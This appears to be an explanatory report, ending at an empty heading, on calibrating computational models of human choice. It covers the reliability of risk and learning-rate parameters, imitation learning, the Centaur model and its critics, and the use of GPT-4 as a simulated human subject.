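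Noise certainly weakens correlations. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For two behavioural tasks, each with a reliability of 0.25, the observed 0.20 becomes:

0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.80

If this figure is right, the tasks measure nearly the same thing and only need repeating. But the correction is valid only if the errors in the two tasks are unrelated. Someone who is tired or misunderstands probabilities may make the same error in both tasks in a session, which would make the results seem to agree.

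However, in a study by Frey and colleagues, reviewed by Zhu and colleagues, scores on eight behavioural tasks had correlations below 0.10 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.63 with scores on the same task six months later. Correcting for this unreliability raises a correlation of 0.10 to only about 0.34, even for the least reliable tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues report a correlation of 0.1 between behavioural tasks and self-descriptions, which the same correction raises to about 0.26. Better measurement would raise these correlations, but they would still be too low for one trait to explain most of what people do.

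Bagaïni and colleagues also tested whether more reliable measures agree more with each other. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the correlations between measures. Whether two measures belonged to the same group accounted for 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life, such as investment or health, accounted for 11.2%. This is evidence against noise as the main cause of the disagreement, although their full model left 72% of the variation unexplained.

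Systematic differences between the measures could also make them agree poorly, even if people did have a single attitude to risk. Somebody without a car can't drive dangerously, and heavy drinking may reflect addiction more than a taste for risk. A lottery task can measure numeracy as well as caution. Repeating the task would make the score more stable without making it a better measure of attitude to risk.

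The evidence best fits several partly related tendencies, which existing tasks measure poorly. The most reliable questions are also the hardest to use in a model, because no formula converts an answer like "fairly willing to take risks" into a value of η. Choices between lotteries do give a value, but Rabin's theorem implies that a value estimated from small gambles may be useless for large ones.

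Experiments give more reliable values for modelling a population than for modelling one person. Zhu and colleagues note that random errors partly cancel when researchers average over many people, so a group's average caution can be stable even if individual scores aren't. That average still applies only to the kind of task that produced it, so a simulation of insurance buyers should take its parameters from choices about insurance. A model of one buyer needs that person's choices from several occasions.

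## Do the parameters of fitted learning models stay the same for one person?

People choosing between described lotteries can read the odds, but someone playing two slot machines has to learn which one pays more. A model of that player needs a learning rate, α, as well as a level of choice consistency, b. Researchers usually estimate both from one session of a few hundred choices. If the estimates describe the player and not just the session, they should be similar a few weeks later, and ideally in a different game too.

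### Fitting a model to one player

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains model fitting with an example of two slot machines that pay 1 or 0. The model gives each machine a value Q, which starts at 0. After each play of a machine, that machine's Q moves a fraction α of the way towards the payout. The softmax rule makes the probability of choosing each machine proportional to e^(bQ).

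Suppose a player chooses the left machine and wins, chooses it again and gets nothing, then switches to the right. To fit the model, the modeller works out how probable these choices are for given values of α and b. With α = 0.2 and b = 10, the first choice has a probability of 50%. The win raises the left machine's value to 0.2, so staying has a probability of 88%. Getting nothing lowers the value to 0.16, so switching has a probability of 17%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.074, the likelihood of this pair of parameters. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the pair with the highest likelihood.

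With α = 0.5 and b = 4, the win raises the value to 0.5, but bQ is again 2, so the chance of staying is still 88%. The two pairs give different predictions only after the second play, when the chance of switching is 27% instead of 17%. This raises the likelihood to 0.118, only 1.6 times as high. If the player had stayed with the left machine, the first pair would have fitted slightly better. A slow learner who acts reliably on small differences in value is therefore hard to distinguish from a fast learner who chooses more carelessly. More trials can distinguish them, but some of the earlier ambiguities remain even with unlimited data.

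With only these three choices, maximum likelihood gives absurd estimates, a learning rate of 1 and the highest b that the modeller allows. A player with α = 1 remembers only the last result, so after getting nothing they value both machines at 0 and choose at random. The likelihood approaches 0.25 as b increases, and no other pair of values gives a higher one.

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation avoids such extremes by assuming that the players' parameters come from a common distribution, which it estimates from everybody's choices. It then pulls each player's estimate towards the group average, an effect called shrinkage. In the simplest case, the weight on the player's own data is:

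S² / (S² + E²)

S is the standard deviation of the true values across people, and E is the standard error of the estimate from the player's choices alone. Suppose S is 1 and that estimate is 2 above average. It shrinks to 1.6 above average if E is 0.5, and to 0.4 if E is 2.

Before trusting either method, modellers can check parameter recovery. They simulate players with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024) did this for 64 combinations of b and separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, with 36 simulated players per combination, each making 240 choices, as in the real experiment. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) also ran this check and recovered the parameters well unless choices were close to random.

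A successful check shows that the fitting works if people follow the model. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) fitted models to simulated players whose behaviour included something the models left out. The models could pass the usual tests of fit and still give biased parameters. Modellers can also pass the check by fixing a parameter they can't estimate. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, learning rate and choice consistency traded off so strongly that the researchers set the learning rate, α, to 0.06 for everybody. They then recovered the remaining parameters with correlations above 0.99, but this doesn't show that anybody's learning rate was 0.06.

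### Testing the same people again

In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (2023), Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues tested people online twice, five weeks apart. In a bandit task (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), 69 people learned which picture in each of eight pairs was better, with 20 choices per pair. In a reversal task, 47 others made 250 choices between a circle and a square, and the better shape changed from time to time. The table gives the reliability of each parameter, which here means the share of the differences between people that persisted between sessions. The researchers also simulated players whose parameters never changed.

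| Task and parameter | Maximum likelihood | Hierarchical | Simulated stable players, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, choice consistency | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Bandit, learning rate for gains | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Bandit, learning rate for losses | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Reversal, choice consistency | about 0 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Reversal, learning rate for gains | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.58 |
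| Reversal, learning rate for losses | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Because reliability was so much higher for the simulated players, Schaaf and colleagues conclude that the real people had changed. The samples were small, but a reliability of 0.22 from 69 people is still clearly below 0.62. It is less clear what changed. Someone might stop learning halfway through and stick with one picture, or use a different strategy in each session, and either would change the fitted learning rate. Mood may explain a little of the change, since people under more stress learned faster from losses in the bandit task, though not in the reversal task. Personality questionnaires given to the same people had reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.93.

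*Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) reported better results from testing 50 people twice, two weeks apart. In a bandit task with four options whose odds kept changing, the reliability was 0.60 for the learning rate from rewards and 0.63 for the learning rate from punishments. In a gambling task without learning, it was 0.68 for loss aversion, 0.78 for risk aversion and 0.80 for choice consistency. These figures are far above the average of 0.25 that Bagaïni and colleagues found for behavioural measures of risk-taking.

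Mkrtchian and colleagues also used the parameters from the first session to predict choices in the second. In the gambling task, a person's own parameters predicted their choices better than the group average did. In the bandit task, the group average predicted choices about as well, even though the learning rates were reasonably reliable. Estimating each person's parameters can still be worthwhile in other tasks. In *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making* (2025), 30 people chose how much effort to make for rewards, and their own parameters predicted their choices across sessions a week apart better than group values did.

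A parameter's average can also change even when its reliability is high. Between Mkrtchian and colleagues' two sessions, average loss aversion fell and people's choices became more consistent. If everyone's λ fell by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, but a simulation that used the old values would overstate everyone's loss aversion.

### Learning the game itself

*Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect of practice. Players saw robots on a conveyor belt and had to learn which ones to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone. The task measures learning and Pavlovian bias, people's tendency to act when they can win something and hold back when they might lose something, even when the opposite is correct.

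In the first experiment, 103 people played, and most returned after 3, 14 and 28 days. They answered correctly 85% of the time on the first day and almost always in later sessions. The parameters for sensitivity to reward and punishment, which play the role of b in this model, nearly tripled between the first two sessions. Reliability was only 0.40 for the learning rate for rewards, and 0.40 and 0.47 for the two Pavlovian biases. Some players had apparently worked out that each robot in need of repair had a counterpart to leave alone, so they could find the answers by elimination.

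Zorowitz and colleagues then removed this shortcut and tested 110 other people. The new version showed 24 robots 8 to 12 times each, instead of eight robots 30 times each. Reliability rose to 0.85 for the reward learning rate and to about 0.7 for the Pavlovian biases. Both versions had 240 trials, so the improvement came from a design that kept people learning, not from more data. Sensitivity still changed between sessions, but by less than before.

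A practice session before the real measurement might help. *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* (2025) tested young people about every nine months. The reliability of the fitted parameters was between 0.11 and 0.48 over the first three sessions and higher over the last two, although the participants were also getting older, which could explain the increase.

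### What makes an estimate reliable

Choices made after somebody has mastered a task contain little information about how fast they learned it. This could be why learning rates were more reliable in Mkrtchian and colleagues' task, where the odds kept changing, than in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, where each pair's odds stayed fixed. But the odds also changed in Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task, and the learning rate for gains had almost no reliability there. The studies also differed in many other ways, including the equations, the delay between sessions and the participants, so comparing them can't show whether changing odds make learning rates more reliable.

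The researchers also tuned the gambling task to each person, which gave it another advantage. They used 90 choices to estimate where the person was indifferent, then offered 120 gambles around that point. Like the designed questions described earlier, these gambles distinguish people with different values of λ. Someone with λ = 1.5 should accept an even chance of winning 18 or losing 10, and someone with λ = 2 should refuse it, but both should accept an even chance of winning 40 or losing 5.

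The choice of model matters too. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart, on three bandit tasks. Their models measured how strongly people followed the payouts they expected and how much they favoured options they knew little about. One task's model also measured how much more random people's choices became as uncertainty grew. The parameters that all three models shared had reliabilities of 0.11 to 0.51. A simple count of how often people switched options was more reliable, at 0.56 to 0.69. In parameter recovery, the randomness parameter had a correlation of −0.79 with the parameter for following expected payouts, so the model could not properly separate them. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022) found that models with fewer parameters generally recovered better,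 and that separate learning rates for wins and losses might be especially harmful.

### When shrinkage flatters a model

That study also found that estimates using group information were far more reliable than maximum likelihood estimates, and Schaaf and colleagues mostly found the same. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024) explain in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* why such gains can be misleading. They simulated people whose true parameter values never changed. Half had precise estimates, with a standard error of 0.5, and half had imprecise ones, with a standard error of 2. The true values had a standard deviation of 1, so reliability was 0.8 within the precise half and 0.2 within the imprecise half.

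The correlation between the two sessions was 0.41 without shrinkage and 0.66 with it. Shrinkage pulls imprecise estimates close to the average, where they hardly affect the correlation, so the higher figure mostly reflects the people whose estimates were precise. The shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they still provide little information about the half of people with imprecise estimates. If everyone's estimates were equally precise, shrinkage would multiply all deviations from the average by the same number and leave the correlation unchanged.

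Researchers can also fit both sessions jointly and treat the correlation between them as another parameter. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' study, this raised the reliability of the punishment learning rate from 0.63 to 0.85. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks, and joint fitting raised the average reliability from 0.43 to 0.64. Joint fitting doesn't always help. In one of the five tasks, three of the four parameters had a reliability of about zero by every method, and joint fitting gave no improvement in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task.

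Katahira and colleagues point out that the joint figure mainly estimates how well people's true values agree between sessions, with the estimation error removed. It is the right figure for judging whether learning rates are stable in principle. A modeller who wants to use one person's estimate from one session needs the lower figure, because that estimate still contains the error. Zorowitz and colleagues' high reliabilities also come from a model that pools the sessions, so they aren't directly comparable with those from separate fits. The improvement between their two experiments is still informative, since they used the same method for both.

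### From one task to another

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave three learning games to 291 people aged 8 to 30 in a single session. In one game, players used sometimes misleading feedback to learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. In another, they chose between two boxes. One box held a coin 75% of the time, the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always correct.

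The average learning rate from good outcomes was 0.22 in the butterfly game, 0.77 in the box game and 0.07 in the button game. It varied more between games than between people playing the same game. People's rankings relative to each other were a little more consistent. Those with noisier choices in the butterfly game tended to have noisier choices in the other two, and the learning rate from good outcomes showed the same pattern. But neither parameter in the box game predicted its counterpart in the button game. Forgetting in one game did not predict forgetting in another, and the learning rate from bad outcomes had, if anything, a negative relationship between the box and button games. Simulated players with the same parameters in every game showed clear relationships between games, so weak fitting methods can't explain most of the inconsistency.

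The learning rate from bad outcomes measures different things in the two games because a bad outcome is stronger evidence in one than in the other. In the box game, finding a box empty is only weak evidence against it if it has been giving rewards. Someone who is 95% sure of having the right box should still be 83% sure after finding it empty once. In the button game, a single error proves that the button is wrong. Learning quickly from bad outcomes therefore improved performance in the button game but worsened it in the box game. With age, this learning rate increased into early adulthood in the button game but dipped to a low point at about 13 to 15 in the box game.

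A parameter's meaning also depends on what else is in the model. The model for the button game had separate parameters for working memory, the ability to hold a few facts in mind, but the butterfly model did not. People's learning rates in the butterfly game were related to their working memory parameters in the button game, so α probably partly reflected how well they remembered recent answers. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that nobody has an "intrinsic learning rate" that researchers could measure using whichever task they chose.

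Pike and colleagues similarly found, in 548 people, that parameters with similar names were mostly unrelated across tasks, except for some that measured choice consistency. The strongest of these correlations was 0.23, or about 0.35 with joint fitting. Witte and colleagues had more success after simplifying their models and combining all three tasks. Their combined measure of the tendency to follow expected payouts had a correlation of 0.78 between sessions. Something about how people choose does seem to persist, but measuring it takes several tasks. The combined measure was also correlated with working memory (r = 0.37), so it may partly reflect general ability.

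### Putting a published parameter into a new simulation

Suppose a modeller wants simulated investors to notice that a share has started paying more. With the average learning rate Eckstein and colleagues found in the box game, an investor's estimate covers 90% of the change after two payments. With the average rates for the same people in the butterfly and button games, this takes ten and 32 payments respectively. The modeller should therefore look for a task with noise, rates of change and memory demands similar to those in the simulation, and use the same equations and units of reward as the model fitted to that task.

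The choice of task can also reverse an agent's attitude to risk. As shown earlier, an agent that learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones undervalues a coin toss for 20 or nothing. In the box game, the average learning rates were 0.77 for good outcomes and 0.62 for bad ones, and an agent with those rates would value the toss at about 11.1. An agent with the button game's rates, 0.07 and 0.03, would value it at 14. Both agents would turn down a sure 10 for the toss, although no player in either game chose between a gamble and a sure sum.

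Parameters from one fit should be used together. In the slot machine example, α = 0.2 with b = 10 and α = 0.5 with b = 4 both gave an 88% chance of staying after a win. If the modeller combines α = 0.5 from one study with b = 10 from another, the chance becomes 99%. With α = 0.2 and b = 4, it is 69%.

In a simulated population, unshrunken estimates make the agents too different from one another, as with the risk scores earlier, and shrunken estimates make them too alike. If reliability is 0.5 and the errors are random, the standard deviation of the unshrunken estimates is about 1.4 times that of the true values, and the standard deviation of the shrunken estimates is about 0.7 times that of the true values. Drawing the agents' parameters from the fitted group distribution avoids both problems. The modeller still has to decide whether the agents are new to the task, because parameters from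 Zorowitz and colleagues' first session would make experienced players far too careless.

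## Can a model trained on human choices replace a calibrated one?

A modeller who distrusts fitted parameters can do without them and train a policy to copy what people did. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. The modeller records the situations s that people faced and the actions a that they took, then adjusts a policy π to minimise:

−(1/N) Σ log π(a | s)

Here N is the number of recorded choices. This average is the negative log-likelihood, or loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gives each of two options a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Minimising the loss is maximum likelihood estimation, as in the slot machine example, but the search covers all the weights of a neural network instead of just α and b. If a child waited for the second sweet 73% of the time, the copy with the lowest loss also waits 73% of the time. The modeller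 never has to decide whether the child is patient and careless or less patient and more consistent.

### How small errors build up

Records of human choices cover only the situations that people got into. Suppose a model trained on them makes a mistake on 1% of its steps in those situations, and its first mistake takes it into a situation outside the records, where it gets every later step wrong. It would make about 0.5 wrong moves on average over 10 steps, and about 37 over 100. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average only one over 100 steps.

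A copy can therefore predict people well and still behave unlike them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predictive from generative performance. In a test of prediction, the model sees the person's real history before every choice, so its own mistakes never carry over. Suppose somebody plays the better of two slot machines, and switches once after the machines swap odds. A model that always repeats the person's last choice predicts every later move except the switch. When it plays by itself, as in a test of generative performance, it never switches. Simulated households and investors face the consequences of their own earlier decisions, so they need good generative performance.

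### Probabilities for whole habits

Behaviour cloning also needs plenty of data from the environment that the modeller wants to simulate. Laidlaw and Dragan designed the Boltzmann policy distribution to need much less. It gives each policy π a starting probability proportional to

e^(bJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The model then updates these probabilities as it watches a person act.

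In the example of the walk to work, suppose b = 1 and there are only three possible habits. Always taking the shorter route B has a return of 2, always taking A has a return of 1, and tossing a coin each day has a return of 1.5. The starting probabilities are then 51%, 19% and 31%. Four days of route A rule out the first habit and make the coin unlikely, so the model predicts A on the fifth day with 95% probability. A softmax choice between single trips, with returns of 2 and 1, would still give A a probability of only 27%.

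Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that receives a list of random numbers along with the state, so that each list produces a different policy. The training favours policies that earn a high return but also keeps them varied. It uses no human data, but the modeller must already know the reward function.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, softmax noise around the best play predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other people's games, although it could learn only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan also used it to train artificial partners, which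 cooperated better than partners trained with softmax noise. But those partners played with a simulated person, and giving them a memory of that person's earlier moves made little difference.

This method keeps some of the advantages of a calibrated model. The return still contains γ, so a modeller can lower γ to get the habits of a less patient population. But the method assumes that people are usually close to optimal. With b = 1, a habit whose return is 10 units below the best policy's starts with about 1/22,000 of that policy's probability. The method is therefore better suited to harmless quirks, like a favourite route, than to procrastination that seriously harms a person.

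### Networks trained on gambles

Everybody knows the goal in Overcooked, but when people choose between gambles, the modeller doesn't know how they value the outcomes. Large datasets can help to find out. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 risky problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It learned the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory from these choices, but also showed that the value people put on an outcome depends on the context. If so, no single exponent and λ can describe even an average person across all gambles.

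Peterson and colleagues also built hybrids by restricting the network to the form of a classical theory. Such a network might still multiply values by decision weights, as prospect theory does, but learn the value and weighting curves from data instead of assuming a formula such as x^0.88. The modeller can then plot and read both curves.

Another kind of hybrid uses a language model to write the theory. Xie, Yu and colleagues, in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, had language models propose formulas, fit their parameters to human choices, criticise the results and recombine the best parts. They used 38,287 recorded trials of offers in the ultimatum game and kept 15% for the final test. The best machine-written formula had a loss of 5.31, compared with 5.95 for the best of three formulas by economists, so it typically assigned nearly twice the probability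 to the actual offer. It has six parameters, in separate terms for self-interest, pressure from the other player and fairness. A modeller can adjust these, which is impossible with an ordinary neural network, but a good fit doesn't show that all six parameters can be identified from the data.

### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in many kinds of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They turned 160 psychology experiments, including gambles, slot machine games and memory tests, into a text dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then added new weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, and trained these to predict each person's next choice from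 the instructions and everything that had happened to that person so far in the experiment.

The researchers trained the model on the choices of 90% of the people, then tested it on the rest and on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the losses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
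| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for 14 established cognitive models, including prospect theory and several reinforcement learning models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

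The comparison favours Centaur, though, because each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody. Suppose half the people in an experiment always wait for the larger payment and half never do. A model with shared parameters gives every choice a probability of 50%. Centaur's input includes the person's earlier choices, so after the first one it could give the correct choice a probability near 100%. Part of its lead therefore comes from information about the individual, which a cognitive model could also use if the modeller fitted it to each person's early choices and tested it on the later ones. In the third row, the cognitive model's parameters came from a game with two machines, and its loss of 0.98 is only slightly better than the 1.10 from guessing at random among three machines.

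### Does Centaur use the task or just the pattern of choices?

Several critics suspect that Centaur mostly continues patterns in people's choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur can beat cognitive models even without a description of the task, but that on other tasks it does worse than those models when it can't see earlier choices.

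In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicts best. It still beat the cognitive models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and when they replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. When they left only the choices, Centaur won on two. But each change made its predictions significantly worse, so it was using at least some of the information they removed.

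The instruction to choose J is a weak test of Centaur's predictions, because anyone who reads it and then sees a long record of a person choosing other letters should expect that person to keep ignoring it. The result matters more to a modeller who wants to know how people would respond to new rules, since it suggests that changing the description of the rules may have too little effect on what Centaur predicts.

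Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself in three tasks. In one, the first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until they swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur had predicted the choices of a simulated learner (α = 0.5, b = 2.5) in this game better than Llama had, but when it played, it was slow to change machines, and in some runs it never did. This task didn't compare Centaur with people, but the other two did. In the second, people explored more when they had six choices left instead of one, but Centaur didn't. The third was a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, and Centaur made far more errors than people.

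Binz and colleagues had already run Centaur on its own choices in the same exploration game, with better results. It earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how often Centaur picked the better machine at each point in the game. A model can match people's average score without matching how their choices change from round to round.

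*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, objects that Centaur has no built-in mechanism to impose the basic limits of human cognition. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report republished by Kritik Bakis, Bowers's team found that Centaur could be prompted to respond in a millisecond and could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. A simulated customer with such a memory would be a poor guide to how real customers cope with a long list of fees.

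Other critics reject the claim that Centaur is a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar outputs aren't enough to show that a system works like a person. A modeller who only needs predictions can accept both points and still use Centaur, but one who wants to change a cause of behaviour, such as present bias, needs a model that includes that cause.

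### Newer tests

Binz's team has since assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report that Centaur predicted people better than its base model on tasks it had not seen in training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. They don't answer the critics point by point, but this is evidence that Centaur learned something general, although the comparison again tests prediction, not how Centaur behaves by itself.

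Oh and Gobet tested more widely whether models rely on shortcuts. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text of 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers then cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced specific details with vague phrases, such as "some points" for the number of points won, the predictions became worse than guessing. They were worse still when only the choices remained.

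The models therefore do use what people saw and were told, and the strongest form of the criticism is wrong, at least for these smaller models. But the experiment can't show how much a person's choices alone reveal. A model that had only lost information could still guess, and these models did worse than guessing. That means they made confident mistakes, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in training.

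Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for predicting new people in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, did as well as Centaur. Doubling the number of people in the data brought smaller and smaller gains. All fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best model without such training in the familiar experiments, but only three did in 18 unfamiliar ones, where larger models did much better than smaller ones. A low loss on new people therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions in a new kind of task.

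### A more impatient population

To test how a savings scheme would work if people were more present-biased, a modeller can lower β in a quasi-hyperbolic model from 0.94 to 0.75 and run the simulation again. Centaur has billions of weights, but none of them corresponds to β, so the modeller can't make the same change by adjusting a single weight.

Describing the population in words may not help. Binz and colleagues gave several general-purpose language models each participant's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where these were available. This raised or lowered the accuracy of individual predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The modeller could instead give Centaur an invented history of impatient choices, since its predictions depend on earlier choices. But Oh and Gobet point out that nobody in Psych-101 or Psych-201 appears in more than one experiment,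 so Centaur's training data doesn't show how a person who is impatient about money behaves when the choice is about exercise.

A new rule causes a similar difficulty. In the four-day report-writing task with β = 0.4, the sophisticated student and the resolute one both write on day 2, so a copy trained on either would be the same. If the teacher brings the deadline forward to day 3, the sophisticated student would put the report off on day 2, because writing costs 2 and waiting costs 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. She foresees this on day 1, when writing costs only 1, so she writes immediately. The resolute student still writes on day 2. The old records can't be used to work out which student the copy should match. The calibrated model can't identify the student from them either, but it gives the modeller two definite predictions and shows that they depend on whether the student foresees her own delay.

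Trained models can still help to improve calibrated ones. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used a language model to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert over the majority. A formula that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability, using an adjustable weight, fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

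The same method could show where a discounting formula fails. If Centaur predicts some choices between payment dates much better than the quasi-hyperbolic model, the modeller can look at what those choices have in common and add the missing term. Oh and Gobet recommend using trained models as a benchmark in this way, but only for kinds of experiment that were in the training data.

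## Can language models stand in for human subjects?

The networks in the last section learned from human choices that someone had to collect. In 2024, Coletta and colleagues proposed generating the choices with a language model instead. They assume that a model trained on enough human writing has learned how people behave. If so, a modeller could describe a person and a situation and have the model predict what that person would do, without working out which γ fits, say, a three-year-old.

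### Ten answers per situation

Coletta and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that newer models have long surpassed. For each situation, they gave it two pieces of text. The first described a person, such as a five-year-old called Janice. The second described the choice and ended with an unfinished sentence ("Janice decides to"), which GPT-4 completed in a few words. They collected ten completions per situation and counted how often each action appeared.

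They then trained a small neural network to choose each action equally often, by minimising

Σ (h(a | s) − π(a | s))²

where h is the share of GPT-4's answers that chose action a in situation s, and π is the network's policy. This is imitation learning again, with squared errors in place of the log-likelihood. In tasks this small, the network is little more than a table of GPT-4's answers, and it can't be more realistic than they are.

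### A fair person who turns down $9

Coletta and colleagues had GPT-4 play Jerry, a responder in the ultimatum game who could accept or reject a share of $10. They described Jerry either simply as a human or as somebody who cares a lot about fairness. The table shows how often he accepted.

| Offer to Jerry | $0–1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6–9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" Jerry | 0% | 20% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
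| "Fair" Jerry | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

The "human" answers fit the experiments in which people often refuse less than $3. Coletta and colleagues then trained a proposer to earn as much as it could from this Jerry, and report that it learned to offer $2. The acceptance rates don't explain this, because offering $2 earns the proposer $1.60 on average (20% of $8), while offering $3 earns it $6.30. Either the trained responder accepted $2 much more often than GPT-4 did, or the proposer had not finished learning.

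The "fair" answers are stranger. GPT-4's Jerry always refused $6 to $9, always accepted $10, and turned down an even split six times out of ten. Somebody might refuse $6 because they dislike getting $2 more than the other player, but each dollar of advantage would have to bother them as much as losing $3. That person would also refuse the whole $10, because it puts them $10 ahead.

The trained agents still ended up dividing the money about equally, as one would expect with a fair responder. Jerry accepted only an even split or an offer of everything, so the proposer could earn money only by offering an even split. A modeller who checked only the final split would not have noticed that Jerry's responses were absurd.

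### A child who waits two months

For the marshmallow test, GPT-4 played children of different ages who could have one sweet now or two later. These are the shares of answers in which the child waited:

| Age | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A modeller could use such answers to calibrate an ordinary agent. The three-year-old's answers match a softmax agent with γ = 0.81 per quarter-hour and b = 2.2, if each sweet is worth 1. The four-year-old's answers fit many pairs of values, because a child who always waits could have any sufficiently high γ and b.

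The pattern with age is plausible, but the comparison with real children is rough. In the 1970 study by Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen that Coletta and colleagues use, most children didn't wait when they could see the rewards, and about 75% waited when the rewards were out of sight. The text given to GPT-4 leaves out whether Janice can see the sweets. Ten answers are also too few to estimate a probability well. If the true rate of waiting were 75%, all ten answers would still be "wait" about 6% of the time.

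When Coletta and colleagues lengthened the wait, the simulated five-year-old refused to wait two years but agreed to wait two months. Both answers are consistent with an exponential agent whose γ is between about 0.989 and 0.999 per day, but an agent that patient is a poor model of a child with a sweet in front of her.

Coletta and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater willingness to wait 15 minutes may reflect how people have changed since the original study. When they asked GPT-4 to play a "rational human", it sometimes turned down a favourable bet, and they attribute this to society's growing concern about risk. Both explanations are possible, but they need evidence from people. Without it, any mismatch between GPT-4 and earlier human subjects could be explained as a change in people, and no result could count against the method.

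### Double or nothing

In the gambling task, one player has just won $5 from another, and either player can add a second $5 bet. The winner would end up with $10 or nothing, and the loser would owe $10 or nothing. The second bet is either fair or favours the winner. When it favours the winner, a player who maximises expected money accepts it as the winner and refuses it as the loser. Prospect theory predicts that winners will often refuse this bet to protect their gain, and that losers will often accept it to escape their loss.

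The table compares GPT-4's acceptance rates with the choices that follow from the 1992 prospect theory parameters, if players measure gains and losses against what they had before the first bet.

| Winner's chance in the second bet | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as winner | 30% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prospect theory as winner | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts | accepts |
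| GPT-4 as loser | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Prospect theory as loser | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |

GPT-4's choices resemble the formula's when it faces losses, but it takes more risk than the formula predicts when it faces gains. Coletta and colleagues used a simulated agent with these parameters as their benchmark for human behaviour and collected no new choices from people. Even a perfect match would therefore show only that GPT-4 reproduces the choices predicted by a famous formula fitted to 25 students.

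### Writing the report

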